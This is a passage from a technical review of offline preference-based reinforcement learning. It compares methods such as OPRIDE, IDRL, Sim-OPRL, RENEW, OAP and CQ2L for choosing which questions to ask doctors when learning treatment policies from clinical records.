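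The ranking also changes with the algorithm that trains the policy. The table above is for AWR. With CQL on Maze2D-Umaze, random pairs scored 87.0 and ensemble disagreement only 54.8. With CQL on Maze2D-Medium, ensemble information gain scored 115.4 and dropout disagreement 1.6. The researchers suggest that the choice of questions interacts with policy training in complex ways, which they leave for future work. A clinic can't assume that a rule that worked with one algorithm will work with another.

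Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement brought no clear benefit over random selection when people answered the questions. Each of the six volunteers judged 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and each rule then selected 15 of them. Averaged over the volunteers, random selection led to a score of 119.8 and ensemble disagreement to 117.3, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers, the scores were 122.5 and 122.6 respectively. They attribute the lack of benefit to the small pools, since finding unusually informative pairs requires many candidates. That is plausible, but the volunteers answered before the program made its selection, so the study couldn't test this explanation by selecting from the full set of records.

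### Why a more accurate reward model may not give a better policy

Suppose a clinic has ten treatments for the same patient, which form 45 pairs. The best treatment gives a reward of 100 and the second best gives 60. One reward model ranks the treatments correctly except that it swaps the top two. It predicts 44 of the 45 comparisons correctly, or 98%, and a policy trained on it gets a reward of 60. A second reward model puts the best treatment first but ranks the other nine in random order. It correctly predicts the nine comparisons that include the best treatment and about half of the other 36, for a total of about 27 of 45, or 60%. A policy trained on it gets a reward of 100.

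Accuracy over all pairs counts every mistake equally, but a mistake affects the policy only if it changes which action looks best. The disagreement and information gain rules are meant to select questions that would correct the reward model's errors anywhere in the records, whether or not those errors affect the policy.

Flow-Merge may be an example. Shin and colleagues measured how often each reward model predicted the preferred segment in held-out pairs.

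| Rule | Correct predictions after ten rounds | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 84.1% | 110.1 |
| Ensemble information gain | 86.1% | 92.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 88.1% | 89.0 |
| Dropout disagreement | 88.4% | 86.2 |
| Dropout information gain | 89.3% | 84.2 |

Ranking the rules by reward model accuracy gives the exact reverse of their ranking by policy score, and the least accurate model produced the best policy. This is one task with three runs per rule, and the other tasks show no such clear pattern, so the result doesn't establish that accuracy does harm. On Maze2D-Medium, information gain produced a much more accurate ensemble than random pairs (82.4% against 68.6%) but almost the same policy score.

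Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem in online learning. When the program selects questions from the agent's entire history, many of them concern behaviour that the current policy would hardly ever produce, so the answers do little to improve it. The researchers call this query-policy misalignment and use it to explain why elaborate selection rules often do only slightly better than random choice.

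The paper's simplest demonstration uses a point that has to travel from one corner of a square to the opposite one. The program could make eight queries, each comparing two five-step segments. Random selection and selection by disagreement both tended to pick segments far from where the current policy was going. Learning was faster with a third rule, which chose at random from only the most recently collected segments.

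They also give a bound that explains why this can work. For a given policy, the average error in the estimated value is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where ε is the average error of the reward model over the states and actions that the policy visits, and α is the error from fitting the value function. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 1. Errors in places that the policy never visits don't enter the bound at all, however large they are.

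On larger tasks, Hu and colleagues chose questions from recent segments and also made two changes to the training. With 100 answers, a simulated walker scored 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE, the standard online method they built on, and 949 for training with the true reward. The training changes account for some of the improvement, but adding only the recent-segment questions to PEBBLE also helped considerably on the three tasks where they tried it. Drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole history instead made the results worse.

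A clinic can't copy this directly, because its policy has no recent behaviour to show. The clinic could instead look for recorded segments in which the doctors did what the current policy would do. Hu and colleagues used a similar calculation to detect misalignment, checking how probable the selected segments' actions were under the current policy.

This would be riskier offline than online, though. The bound applies to evaluating one policy, but training has to choose among many. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a very high reward to a treatment that the current policy doesn't use. The bound is unaffected, but the next round of training will change the policy to use that treatment, and offline nobody will see the result and correct the reward. The reward model therefore has to be right about every policy that training might plausibly select.

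### Questions that bear on the best policy

Suppose four behaviours are open to the same patient, and two models estimate the value of each.

| Behaviour | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Model 1 rates A highest, and model 2 rates B highest. Both rate C and D much lower. A question comparing A and B would therefore help decide what to do, while one comparing C and D would only show which of two bad options is worse. The disagreement rule still scores both questions 0.25, because the models split one to one on each pair.

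Yang and colleagues use a different score in OPRIDE. For two segments τ₁ and τ₂ and two value models V₁ and V₂, it is

| (V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂)) |

For A and B, the score is |3 − (−2)| = 5. For C and D, it is |−1 − 1| = 2. The program selects the pair with the highest score for comparison. The score also equals the difference between the two models' estimates of how much better the first segment is than the second. Model 1 rates A 2 higher than B, and model 2 rates A 3 lower than B, so their estimates differ by 5.

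The table below compares the three scores. For the information gain, it treats the values as returns in the Bradley-Terry model.

| Pair | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) | OPRIDE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 5 |
| C and D | 0.25 | 0.16 | 2 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.003 | 4 |

Information gain also ranks A and B first here, because the models make more confident predictions about that pair. It would not do so in general, because it does not depend on whether either behaviour is good. The third row shows a weakness of OPRIDE's score. Both models rate A well above C, so the doctor's answer is almost certain, yet the pair scores 4 because the models disagree about how much better A is.

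The example is simplified. In practice, the two models are samples from a wide range of reward functions that fit the answers so far, so an answer about C and D may reveal very little about A and B. If these two models were the only possibilities, the answer would also be evidence about A and B, because it would help show which model was right.

More importantly, all four behaviours start from the same state, whereas recorded segments start from different ones. If C and D were treatments for a much sicker patient, their values would be low whatever the doctors did, but the choice between them could still matter a great deal. A policy has to act in bad states as well as good ones, so a low value doesn't by itself make a segment irrelevant.

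### Information directed reward learning

The idea of choosing questions to identify the best policy predates OPRIDE. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps on a grid containing four foods. Two routes could be best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the person's opinion of those two foods can't affect which route is better. The robot needs ratings for only the apple and the corn, rather than all four foods.

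Their method, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. To find policies that might be best, it draws a reward function from this distribution, trains a policy for it, and repeats the process to build up a set of candidates. It then chooses each question in two steps:

1. Among the candidates, find the two policies π₁ and π₂ whose difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
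2. Ask the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about that difference.

The question can be any rating or comparison whose answer helps distinguish the two policies, even if it doesn't compare them directly. The method ignores uncertainty that affects both policies equally, such as the value of the cherry.

In one test of IDRL, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The program could get 20 ratings of short clips. A swimming robot ended with a suboptimality of 2.4 using IDRL, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with questions chosen for information about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. IDRL's first questions were about clips near the start of the corridor, and later questions were about clips further along as the policy improved. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's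 policies were much better, although its learned reward was not necessarily closer to the true one overall.

These were ratings, but Lindner and colleagues also tested IDRL with 1,400 comparisons on eight standard robot tasks. On average, it did better than choosing comparisons at random, though the results varied by task, and it did worse on a few, including HalfCheetah.

The candidate policies are the difficulty for a clinic, because IDRL runs each one to find which states it visits and assumes that doing so takes few resources. An offline learner has to estimate those states from the records, and the estimate will be poor for candidates that the records hardly cover.

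Computing time is less of an obstacle, since the questions in the corridor tests remained useful even when the candidates were out of date. When the program found its candidates only at the start, suboptimality rose to 7.6 for the swimming robot and 12 for the four-legged one, but both were still lower than with random questions.

OPRIDE and IDRL both seek information about the best policy rather than the reward function, though Yang and colleagues wrongly present this as a difference between them. The practical difference is that OPRIDE needs no explicit candidates. After each answer, it updates its reward models, trains a value function for each one on the recorded data, and compares the values of recorded segments.

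### Whether OPRIDE's rule keeps to policies that might be best

Yang and colleagues analyse a theoretical version of their method that does use candidates. It collects the reward functions consistent with the answers so far and finds the best policy for each under a pessimistic estimate of value. These policies form the candidate set. It then selects the two candidates whose difference in value varies most between reward functions, and asks about a trajectory from each. In the example with four behaviours, only A and B would be candidates, so the program could never ask about C and D.

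The rule in their experiments drops this restriction. It selects the highest-scoring pair of recorded segments, without checking that either one resembles something a good policy would do. In the example, A and B happened to have the highest score. Suppose we add two more behaviours for the same patient, E, with values of 1 and 6 under the two models, and F, with values of 6 and 1. Neither is the best behaviour under either model, but the pair scores |−5 − 5| = 10, twice as much as A and B, so the program would select E and F for comparison. Selecting by information gain would give the same result, with 0.94 bits for E and F against 0.60 for A and B.

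An example in Yang and colleagues' appendix has the same difficulty. Two actions end the episode immediately, with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. Two other actions give a known reward of zero and lead to a state with a high return. Yang and colleagues point out that a rule based on differences in reward would compare the first two actions, and that the answer would be useless because the best policy takes neither.

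But replacing rewards with values doesn't solve this. An action that ends the episode has a value equal to its reward, so the two value models can still differ on the first pair by as much as before. The other two actions have the same known reward and lead to the same place, so that pair scores zero. OPRIDE's practical rule would therefore also select the useless comparison, unless the models differ even more on some other pair.

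Their theoretical guarantee therefore applies to a stricter rule than the one they tested. The practical rule may still tend to find relevant pairs. A value adds up the rewards of many later steps, so the models' value estimates can differ more for a segment that leads to a long stretch of good behaviour than for one that soon ends. Whether this tendency holds depends on the task.

Restoring the restriction offline would mean training a policy for each plausible reward function, then scoring only segments whose recorded actions some of those policies would take. The actions have to be checked state by state because a segment with a low value may show the best available treatment for a very sick patient.

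### Results with OPRIDE

The main experiments allowed ten comparisons per task and averaged scores over five training runs. On ten Meta-World tasks, the reported averages were 65.3 for OPRIDE, 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for OPRL. The ten scores listed for OPRIDE average 67.3, so the reported 65.3 seems to be too low by mistake. Across all 24 Meta-World tasks in the appendix, which include those ten, the averages are 61.3 for OPRIDE, 52.5 for IDRL and 32.9 for OPRL, and OPRIDE scored higher than IDRL on 21 tasks.

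On six AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, IDRL 52.8 and OPRL 27.1. OPRL's average is low largely because it scored zero on both medium-sized mazes. A method that asked random questions but used the same type of reward model as OPRIDE averaged 51.7, so better questions can't explain most of OPRIDE's lead over OPRL on these tasks.

OPRL may also have been at a disadvantage. According to the appendix, each of its seven models started with one random comparison, and three later rounds added one chosen comparison each, for a total of ten. OPRL's rule therefore appears to have chosen only three of its ten questions. The earlier results on Halfcheetah suggest that disagreement is not very informative when the models have seen so few answers.

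In a separate experiment that better isolates the choice of questions, Yang and colleagues changed only the rule for selecting pairs. They kept OPRIDE's policy training, including its adjustment of the discount where value estimates are uncertain.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | OPRIDE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
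| door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, random pairs scored 58.1, disagreement 56.8 and OPRIDE's rule 83.5, so disagreement again did no better than random choice. OPRIDE's rule scored highest on every task. It made almost no difference on button-press-wall, but on peg-insert-side and sweep it turned a near failure into a good policy. Without those two tasks, the average gap between random pairs and OPRIDE's rule shrinks from 25 points to about 13.

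The paper presents a second experiment in which the program looked for differences in reward instead of value. All seven scores for the reward-based rule, and their reported spreads, are identical to those for disagreement in the table above. These are almost certainly the same runs under another name, so it isn't clear which of the two rules the researchers compared with theirs.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on five Atari games with 15 human evaluators, who each made 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE scored highest on all five, with 256.7 on Breakout against 153.7 for IDRL and 125.9 for OPRL, and 17.8 on Pong against 15.3 and 9.6. They mention only comparisons selected by OPRIDE's rule and don't explain where the other methods got their answers. If all the methods trained on the same comparisons, the results reflect differences in training and aren't evidence about which questions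 to ask.

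## Asking about trajectories simulated in a learned model

OPRL and OPRIDE ask only about recorded segments. Sometimes these segments don't include the comparison needed to identify the best policy, even though every step of the two behaviours to be compared was recorded. Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues' method, uses a learned transition model to join such steps into simulated trajectories and asks people about those. It can need far fewer answers, but the simulated trajectories are only as realistic as the model.

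### Comparisons that the records lack

Pace and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy environment called the Star MDP, in which four outer states surround a central one. A run visits three states, and the 40 recorded runs follow two routes:

- start, centre, bad state
- bad state, centre, good state

Suppose each state has a fixed reward. The returns of the two routes are r(start) + r(centre) + r(bad) and r(bad) + r(centre) + r(good), so the difference between them is

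r(start) − r(good)

The reward of the bad state cancels when people compare these two routes, so no number of comparisons between them will show that the state is bad. Pace and colleagues report that learning from recorded pairs is possible here but slow. This is probably because each move fails one time in ten, which would leave a few recorded runs that deviate from the two routes.

The best route that can be built from the recorded moves goes from the start through the centre to the good state. No recorded trajectory follows the whole route, but both of its moves are in the data, so a transition model can simulate it. If a person compares it with the route from the start through the centre to the bad state, the two returns differ by r(good) − r(bad), which is the quantity needed to choose the policy's move from the centre.

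The earlier example of doctors who always gave exactly one high dose has the same structure. Comparing their recorded treatments can't show whether two high doses are better than none, but a learned model can be used to simulate both treatments so that they can be compared. This works only if patients who have just had a high dose resemble some of those who received one at the second step. Otherwise the model's prediction of what a second high dose would do is a guess.

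### The Sim-OPRL procedure

Sim-OPRL works as follows:

1. Fit five transition models to the records. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the data, so the models tend to differ where the data are thin.
2. Fit five reward models to the answers collected so far, in the same way.
3. For each reward model, train a policy inside the average of the transition models, with a penalty wherever the transition models disagree. These five policies are the candidates.
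4. Simulate ten trajectories with each candidate.
5. Among pairs of trajectories from different candidates, find the one whose predicted preference is most uncertain, and ask the labeller about it.
6. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

To save computing time, Pace and colleagues refitted the reward models only after each batch of questions. Each batch had four questions in the two smallest environments and 100 in a simulation of sepsis.

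At step 3, the candidate for reward model i maximises the total of

Rᵢ(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The uncertainty u(s, a) is the largest difference between any two transition models' predictions, multiplied by the highest possible return. Suppose one model gives a patient a 90% chance of stabilising and a 10% chance of deteriorating, while another gives 60% and 40%. The predictions differ by 0.3 for each outcome, or 0.6 in total. If the highest possible return is 1 and no two models differ more, u is 0.6.

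The uncertainty at step 5 is the largest gap between any two reward models' predicted probabilities that the labeller will prefer the first trajectory. If the five models predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the gap is 0.7. Unlike a count of votes, this measure is small when the models split evenly but all predict probabilities close to 0.5.

Every simulated trajectory comes from a candidate, so the queries cover only behaviour that would be best under some plausible reward. In the earlier example with six behaviours for the same patient, the program would compare A and B, whereas OPRIDE's practical rule would choose E and F. Pace and colleagues took the idea of training one candidate per reward model from IDRL, which runs its candidates in the environment.

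Five candidates may be too few, though. In the theoretical version, the candidate set includes a best policy for every reward function consistent with the answers, so it very probably contains the best policy for the true reward. In practice, if none of the five reward models resembles the true reward, the program may never simulate the behaviour people would like most.

### Why the method treats the two uncertainties differently

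Suppose the clinic's records often show dose A for a condition and rarely show dose B. One reward model, applied to the simulated outcomes, predicts a return of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. The transition models' predictions are close for A (u = 0.1) but differ widely for B (u = 0.8). With λ = 1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1, so the candidate policy gives A.

Without the penalty, the candidate would give B, and the program might show a doctor a simulated recovery under B next to a slower recovery under A. The doctor would presumably prefer the faster recovery, but that wouldn't show that B causes fast recoveries. The final policy is also penalized for uncertain transitions, so it would probably avoid B whatever the doctor said, and the question would be wasted.

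The doctor's answers can reduce uncertainty about the reward, but not about the transitions. Sim-OPRL therefore chooses trajectories on which the reward models disagree and avoids those on which the transition models disagree. In Pace and colleagues' error bound, drawing questions from the candidates this way removes the coefficient for reward coverage.

The strength of the penalty, λ, can change which dose scores higher. With λ = 0.5, dose A scores 0.55 and dose B scores 0.5. With λ = 0.3, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.66. The theory doesn't provide a usable value, and Pace and colleagues set λ by hand, to 0.5 in the two smallest environments and 1 in the sepsis simulation. Unlike a researcher with a simulator, a clinic can't check whether a different value would have worked better.

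### How many answers the method needs

Pace and colleagues presented their results at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They counted the answers each method needed before its policy came within 20 points of the best possible return on a 0-to-100 scale. The table gives averages over six runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Environment | Sim-OPRL | Uncertain recorded pairs | Random recorded pairs | Online method |
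|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 4 ± 2 | 30 ± 4 | 32 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 |
| Gridworld | 49 ± 7 | 66 ± 7 | 105 ± 11 | 32 ± 4 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 41 ± 5 | 53 ± 5 | 92 ± 7 | 25 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 50 ± 10 | 71 ± 8 | 108 ± 9 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis simulation | 225 ± 46 | 642 ± 72 | – | 75 ± 11 |

The two methods that use recorded pairs are versions of OPRL. The sepsis simulation has no number for random pairs, presumably because that method never reached the target. The online method, which Pace and colleagues adapted from earlier theoretical work, runs its candidates in the real environment and adds the results to its data, so its transition model improves as it collects answers. An offline method can't do this, and in the sepsis simulation Sim-OPRL needed three times as many answers as the online method.

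In the Star MDP, Sim-OPRL needed 87% fewer answers than asking about uncertain recorded pairs. It needed 65% fewer in the sepsis simulation and 23% to 30% fewer in the other three environments. If a doctor needs two minutes to compare two courses of treatment, the reduction in the sepsis simulation, from 642 answers to 225, would cut the work from more than 21 hours to 7.5. That could determine whether a clinic has time to collect the answers.

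All the offline methods used the same kind of transition model and final training, so the differences should come from the questions. This is a cleaner comparison than most of those in the previous section, but Sim-OPRL had many more pairs to choose from. When choosing each question from recorded trajectories, the program searched only 45 pairs for the most uncertain one. Five candidates with ten simulated trajectories each form 1,000 pairs from different candidates. Some of Sim-OPRL's advantage may therefore come from the wider search rather than from simulation. The wider search can't explain much of the result in the Star MDP, where almost all the recorded runs follow the same two routes.

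In the Star MDP, Sim-OPRL needed an average of 4 answers to reach the target, which is a single batch, so on average it succeeded with questions chosen before it had received any answers. The reward models then differed only in their random starting weights, so the method probably succeeded by simulating varied routes rather than by learning which questions to ask. The online method's 75 answers in the sepsis simulation are harder to explain, because one batch was 100. The researchers either estimated values between batches or used a smaller batch for this result.

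The advantage also depends on the number of answers collected. With 30 answers on HalfCheetah-Random, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and asking about uncertain recorded pairs scored 47, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The sepsis simulation

The sepsis experiment resembles the clinic's problem but is much simpler. Its simulator, which Oberst and Sontag published in 2019, describes a patient by heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, blood glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. Together with the current treatments, these give 1,440 states. At each step the policy can turn antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off, for eight combinations. A patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies.

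A program generated the 225 answers needed here from this hidden reward, and no doctor judged a simulated patient. Pace and colleagues generated answers from a hidden reward in all their experiments.

A reward that depends only on survival makes many questions uninformative. If nine in ten recorded patients survived, only 18% of random pairs would contain one survivor and one death. In the rest, the two returns would be equal and the labeller could only guess. This may be why random pairs did so badly. A doctor could often distinguish between two survivors, for instance by how long each spent on a ventilator, so real answers might be more informative than simulated ones.

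The records were also favourable, with 10,000 simulated stays of up to 20 steps in which a nearly optimal policy with 10% noise chose the treatments. That gives up to 200,000 steps, an average of up to about 17 for each of the 11,520 combinations of state and treatment. The clinic's records have 48 measurements per patient, most of them continuous, so no two states are likely to be identical and the transition model has to generalise much further.

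With records this good, imitation might already perform well. Li and colleagues found that offline training on expert data can succeed even with a wrong reward. Pace and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a policy trained on a meaningless reward, so it shows how the methods for choosing questions rank, but not how much the answers improved the policy over copying the simulated doctors.

### Removing the pessimism

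In the Star MDP, Pace and colleagues also tested three versions of Sim-OPRL, each with one part removed. The fourth outer state never appears in the records, so the transition models' predictions about how to reach it are only guesses.

One version of the program kept the same questioning procedure but trained the final policy without a penalty for uncertainty, and its returns fell. The full method avoids the unrecorded state because the data contain no information on how to reach it, and would avoid it even if given the true reward. Without the penalty, a policy can try to reach that state based on a single model's unsupported prediction.

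Another version, which kept the penalty in the final policy but dropped it from the simulations, also performed worse. Its candidates could lead to the unrecorded state, so some of the questions were about trajectories that the final policy would avoid. Pace and colleagues point out that applying an online method to recorded data without changing it would produce this version.

The last version kept both penalties but picked any two candidate policies instead of the two whose trajectories the reward models disagreed about most. This also lowered the returns, so restricting the questions to candidate policies isn't enough by itself.

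These tests support the explanation for Sim-OPRL's design, but only in an environment with five states, one of which is missing from the records. The paper doesn't report the same tests for the sepsis simulation, where the transition models could be wrong in less obvious ways.

### Simulated futures that could never happen

The penalty protects the method only where the transition models disagree. Pace and colleagues prove that a policy's penalised value is no higher than its true value if the models disagree by at least as much as their actual error. But five models trained on nearly the same data can all make the same mistake, which leaves the penalty close to zero.

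Suppose the clinic's doctors gave high doses of vasopressors mainly to patients who looked close to death, and that none of the 48 variables captures how a patient looked. All five transition models would learn that high doses tend to precede death, and they would agree because the pattern is in the records. The candidates would then withhold vasopressors, and the program would show doctors simulated patients whose blood pressure recovers without treatment.

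A doctor asked which patient did better would choose the one who recovered. The reward model sees the actions as well as the states, so it may give some of the credit to withholding the drug. More questions like this would use up the query budget on trajectories that can't occur, and could strengthen the policy's mistake.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes the same effect in a maze. Two simulated routes lead from the same start to the same goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because the transition model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall. Someone asked which route is better may well choose the shorter one.

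Recorded segments don't have this problem, because everything in them happened. An error in the transition model still harms the final policy if the policy trains inside that model, as it does in all of Pace and colleagues' offline methods. In Sim-OPRL, the same error also affects the questions.

Even an accurate simulation may be hard to judge. The model produces only a sequence of numbers, whereas a recorded stay comes with notes, scans and the doctors' reasons for what they did. Small errors can also accumulate over 18 steps, until the simulated patient has a combination of measurements that no real patient would have. A doctor might reasonably refuse to compare two such patients. The labeller in the experiments was a program that could add up the rewards of any sequence, even an impossible one, so the experiments can't show how often people would find the questions unanswerable.

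### Asking which simulation is more realistic

Comparing outcomes can't correct a transition model, but a different question can. Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask which of two simulated segments is more realistic. They use the Bradley-Terry model again, but with the logarithm of a segment's probability under the transition model in place of its return. The predicted chance that the labeller finds A more realistic than B is then

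L(A) / (L(A) + L(B))

where L is the probability that the model gives to the segment's sequence of states, given the actions. Suppose two segments are identical except for one step. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to walking through a wall and 0.3 to being stopped by it. It therefore predicts that the labeller will choose the stopped agent with probability 0.3/0.9, or one third. If the labeller does choose it, training raises the 0.3 and lowers the 0.6.

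RENEW starts most of its simulations in states where an ensemble of transition models disagrees. Sim-OPRL avoids such states, but seeking them out makes sense in RENEW because the answers can reduce the disagreement.

In mazes of four sizes, the researchers trained each transition model on 500 recorded steps and then corrected it with 1,600 comparisons. The share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2% in the 10 × 10 maze and from 87.9% to 94.9% in the 20 × 20 maze. When the simulations started from random states, it reached 93.2% in both mazes. The tests did not measure the return of a policy trained in the corrected model.

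The simplest version of the method needed about a million comparisons to learn a model from scratch as well as it could be learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a recorded transition shows the whole next state. Recording another 1,000 transitions is clearly better wherever it is possible.

A program also supplied all of these answers by checking which segment was closer to the true next states. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect people to recognise obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls, but don't claim that they could judge subtler physical laws. A doctor would probably notice if a simulated patient's blood pressure returned to normal within minutes of a collapse. A 20% error in the simulated effect of a vasopressor would be much harder to spot and could still change which dose looks best.

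A clinic could use the idea more modestly by letting doctors mark a simulated stay as impossible. A few dozen such marks would be too few to retrain the transition model, but they could show where it is wrong before the clinic uses its remaining queries there.

### Privacy

Another advantage of simulation, according to Pace and colleagues, is that experts don't have to look at real patients' records. Hospitals carefully control access to these, so a clinic might find it easier to consult outside doctors about synthetic patients. The benefit is smaller for the clinic's own doctors, who can often see the records already.

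The researchers suggest this as a possible benefit but didn't test it. A synthetic patient isn't automatically anonymous. A transition model trained on real stays may reproduce an unusual one almost exactly, especially if few other patients were similar, and a simulation that starts from a real patient's first measurements reveals at least those measurements. The clinic would have to check how closely its simulated stays match individual records. The penalty for uncertain transitions may help a little, since it steers the candidates away from rarely recorded situations, but it wasn't designed to protect privacy.

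### Later methods that still need the environment

Some more recent methods also combine a learned model with preferences but can't replace Sim-OPRL in a clinic. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with no recorded data. It plans by simulating trajectories in an ensemble of transition models, carries out the first planned action in the real environment, observes the result and plans again. People compare segments of what the agent actually did, so they are never asked about impossible futures.

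UBP2 adds a bonus for uncertain transitions, whereas Sim-OPRL subtracts a penalty for them. In the example with two doses, adding u with a weight of 1 gives dose A a score of 0.7 and dose B a score of 1.7, so UBP2 would try B. This is sensible online, where trying B produces the data that the transition models lack, but in the clinic it would mean choosing a treatment because its effects are unknown.

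*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first uses an expert's recorded demonstrations to narrow down the possible policies. It then collects comparisons in an online phase, so only the first stage suits a clinic that can't try out new policies.

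## Asking which of two actions is better

People can also help when the records already contain rewards. Even if the clinic agrees on a reward and attaches it to every recorded step, its records don't show whether a dose that no doctor gave would have worked better than the one given. Two methods, OAP and CQ2L, therefore have a labeller compare the action recorded in a state with the one that the current policy would choose there.

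The answers change which action training keeps the policy close to in that state, rather than going into a reward model. Unlike the comparisons discussed so far, they also require prediction. A doctor who compares two finished hospital stays judges which outcome is better, but a doctor who compares two doses for one patient has to predict what each would do. The answer is therefore partly a claim about causes, and it depends on how well the doctor can predict.

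### Replacing the recorded action

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OAP, short for Offline-with-Action-Preferences, in *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query*. Most of their experiments add it to TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that trains the policy to maximise

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the policy's action, a is the recorded one and λ is a weight. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the records. OAP replaces a with ã, the action that the labeller preferred:

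λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − ã)²

If the doctors gave a dose of 2 and the policy proposes 5, the penalty is 9. It stays at 9 if the labeller prefers the recorded dose, but falls to 0 if the labeller prefers the policy's dose. In that second case, the policy would now be penalised for moving back towards 2.

To choose its questions, the program ranks the recorded states by the distance between the two actions and asks about the states where it is largest, because value estimates are most likely to be wrong there. It asks 10,000 questions after every 100,000 training steps, until it has asked 100,000 questions. On mazes and a robotic hand, this worked much better than asking all the questions right after the initial training. On simulated walking and running tasks, the two schedules worked about equally well.

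Because 100,000 answers cover only a small part of a large dataset, OAP also trains a network to predict the labeller's choice in the remaining states. The network uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. On 12 locomotion datasets from D4RL, OAP needed these predicted answers to outperform TD3+BC, which uses no answers. TD3+BC averaged 56.4 and OAP 64.9, but OAP with only the real answers averaged 50.9.

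The researchers conclude that 100,000 queries are too few, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. One possible cause of the loss is the selection rule, which relaxes the policy's link to the records in the states where the policy already differs most from them.

OAP's tolerance for mistaken answers is also uncertain. On two Hopper datasets, answers from mediocre labellers helped more than a short period of online practice did. The paper also gives a bound suggesting that mistakes do little harm when the data contain many different states. However, the proof replaces the sum of the errors over all states with twice the largest single error. If the error is 0.1 in each of 1,000 states, the sum is 100 and the replacement is 0.2. Without that step, the estimated harm doesn't shrink as the number of states grows, so only the experiments support this tolerance.

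### How a correct answer can inflate a value

Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026) argue in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* that selection by distance favours actions unlike any in the records, which they call query shift. This is especially harmful in algorithms such as CQL, which raise the estimated values of recorded actions and lower those of others. If a preferred action replaces the recorded one, training raises the preferred action's value instead.

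Suppose a recorded dose has a true value of 5 and an unrecorded dose has a true value of 6. The labeller correctly prefers the second, but the answer doesn't show by how much. Training raises the second dose's estimated value, and because that dose has no recorded outcome to correct the estimate, it can rise past 6. If it reaches 9, the error spreads to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues report that performance fell substantially when they applied OAP to CQL.

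Their own method, CQ2L (Conservative Query Q-Learning), first measures how familiar each proposed action is. A network trained on the records receives a state and an action and tries to reproduce the action. It learns to succeed with recorded actions and to fail with random ones. The familiarity score is

M(s, a) = exp(−(c² / 2) × (distance between the network's output and a)²)

where c sets the scale. The score is 1 for a perfect reproduction and approaches 0 as the error grows. Typical scores differ between datasets, so the cut-off depends on their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

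threshold = μ − nσ

With a mean of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.05 and n = 2, the threshold is 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.8. The program still looks for two actions that are far apart, but it skips any proposed action that doesn't score above the threshold. A smaller n raises the threshold, which keeps the questions closer to the records.

### Varying the constraint

CQ2L then trains its value function to minimise the average of

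α × [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, ã)] + ½ × [Q(s, a) − target]²

The target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. The preferred action ã starts as the recorded action and changes only if the labeller chooses the policy's proposal. The first term lowers the value of the policy's current action and raises the value of ã. These two effects cancel if the policy already takes ã.

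The weight α depends on the familiarity of the policy's current action. In the simplest version it is α₀(1 − M), so a familiar action is hardly constrained and an unfamiliar one is constrained strongly. Most actions had high scores, however, which made the constraint weak almost everywhere. The final version therefore multiplies α₀ by

(1 − M)^σ × exp(M / (βμ))

where β adjusts the slope. The exponent appears to lack a minus sign. With μ = 0.9, σ = 0.05 and β = 1, the factor rises from 1.68 at M = 0.5 to 2.42 at M = 0.9, so more familiar actions would get a stronger constraint. With a minus sign the values are 0.55 and 0.33, which fits the behaviour that Zhou and colleagues describe. Anyone who reimplements the method should check this.

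As intended, the policy learns mainly from recorded rewards when its actions are familiar. When they are very unfamiliar, the program asks no question and training pulls the policy back towards the recorded action. The answers matter most for actions between these extremes, near the edge of the data.

### Results

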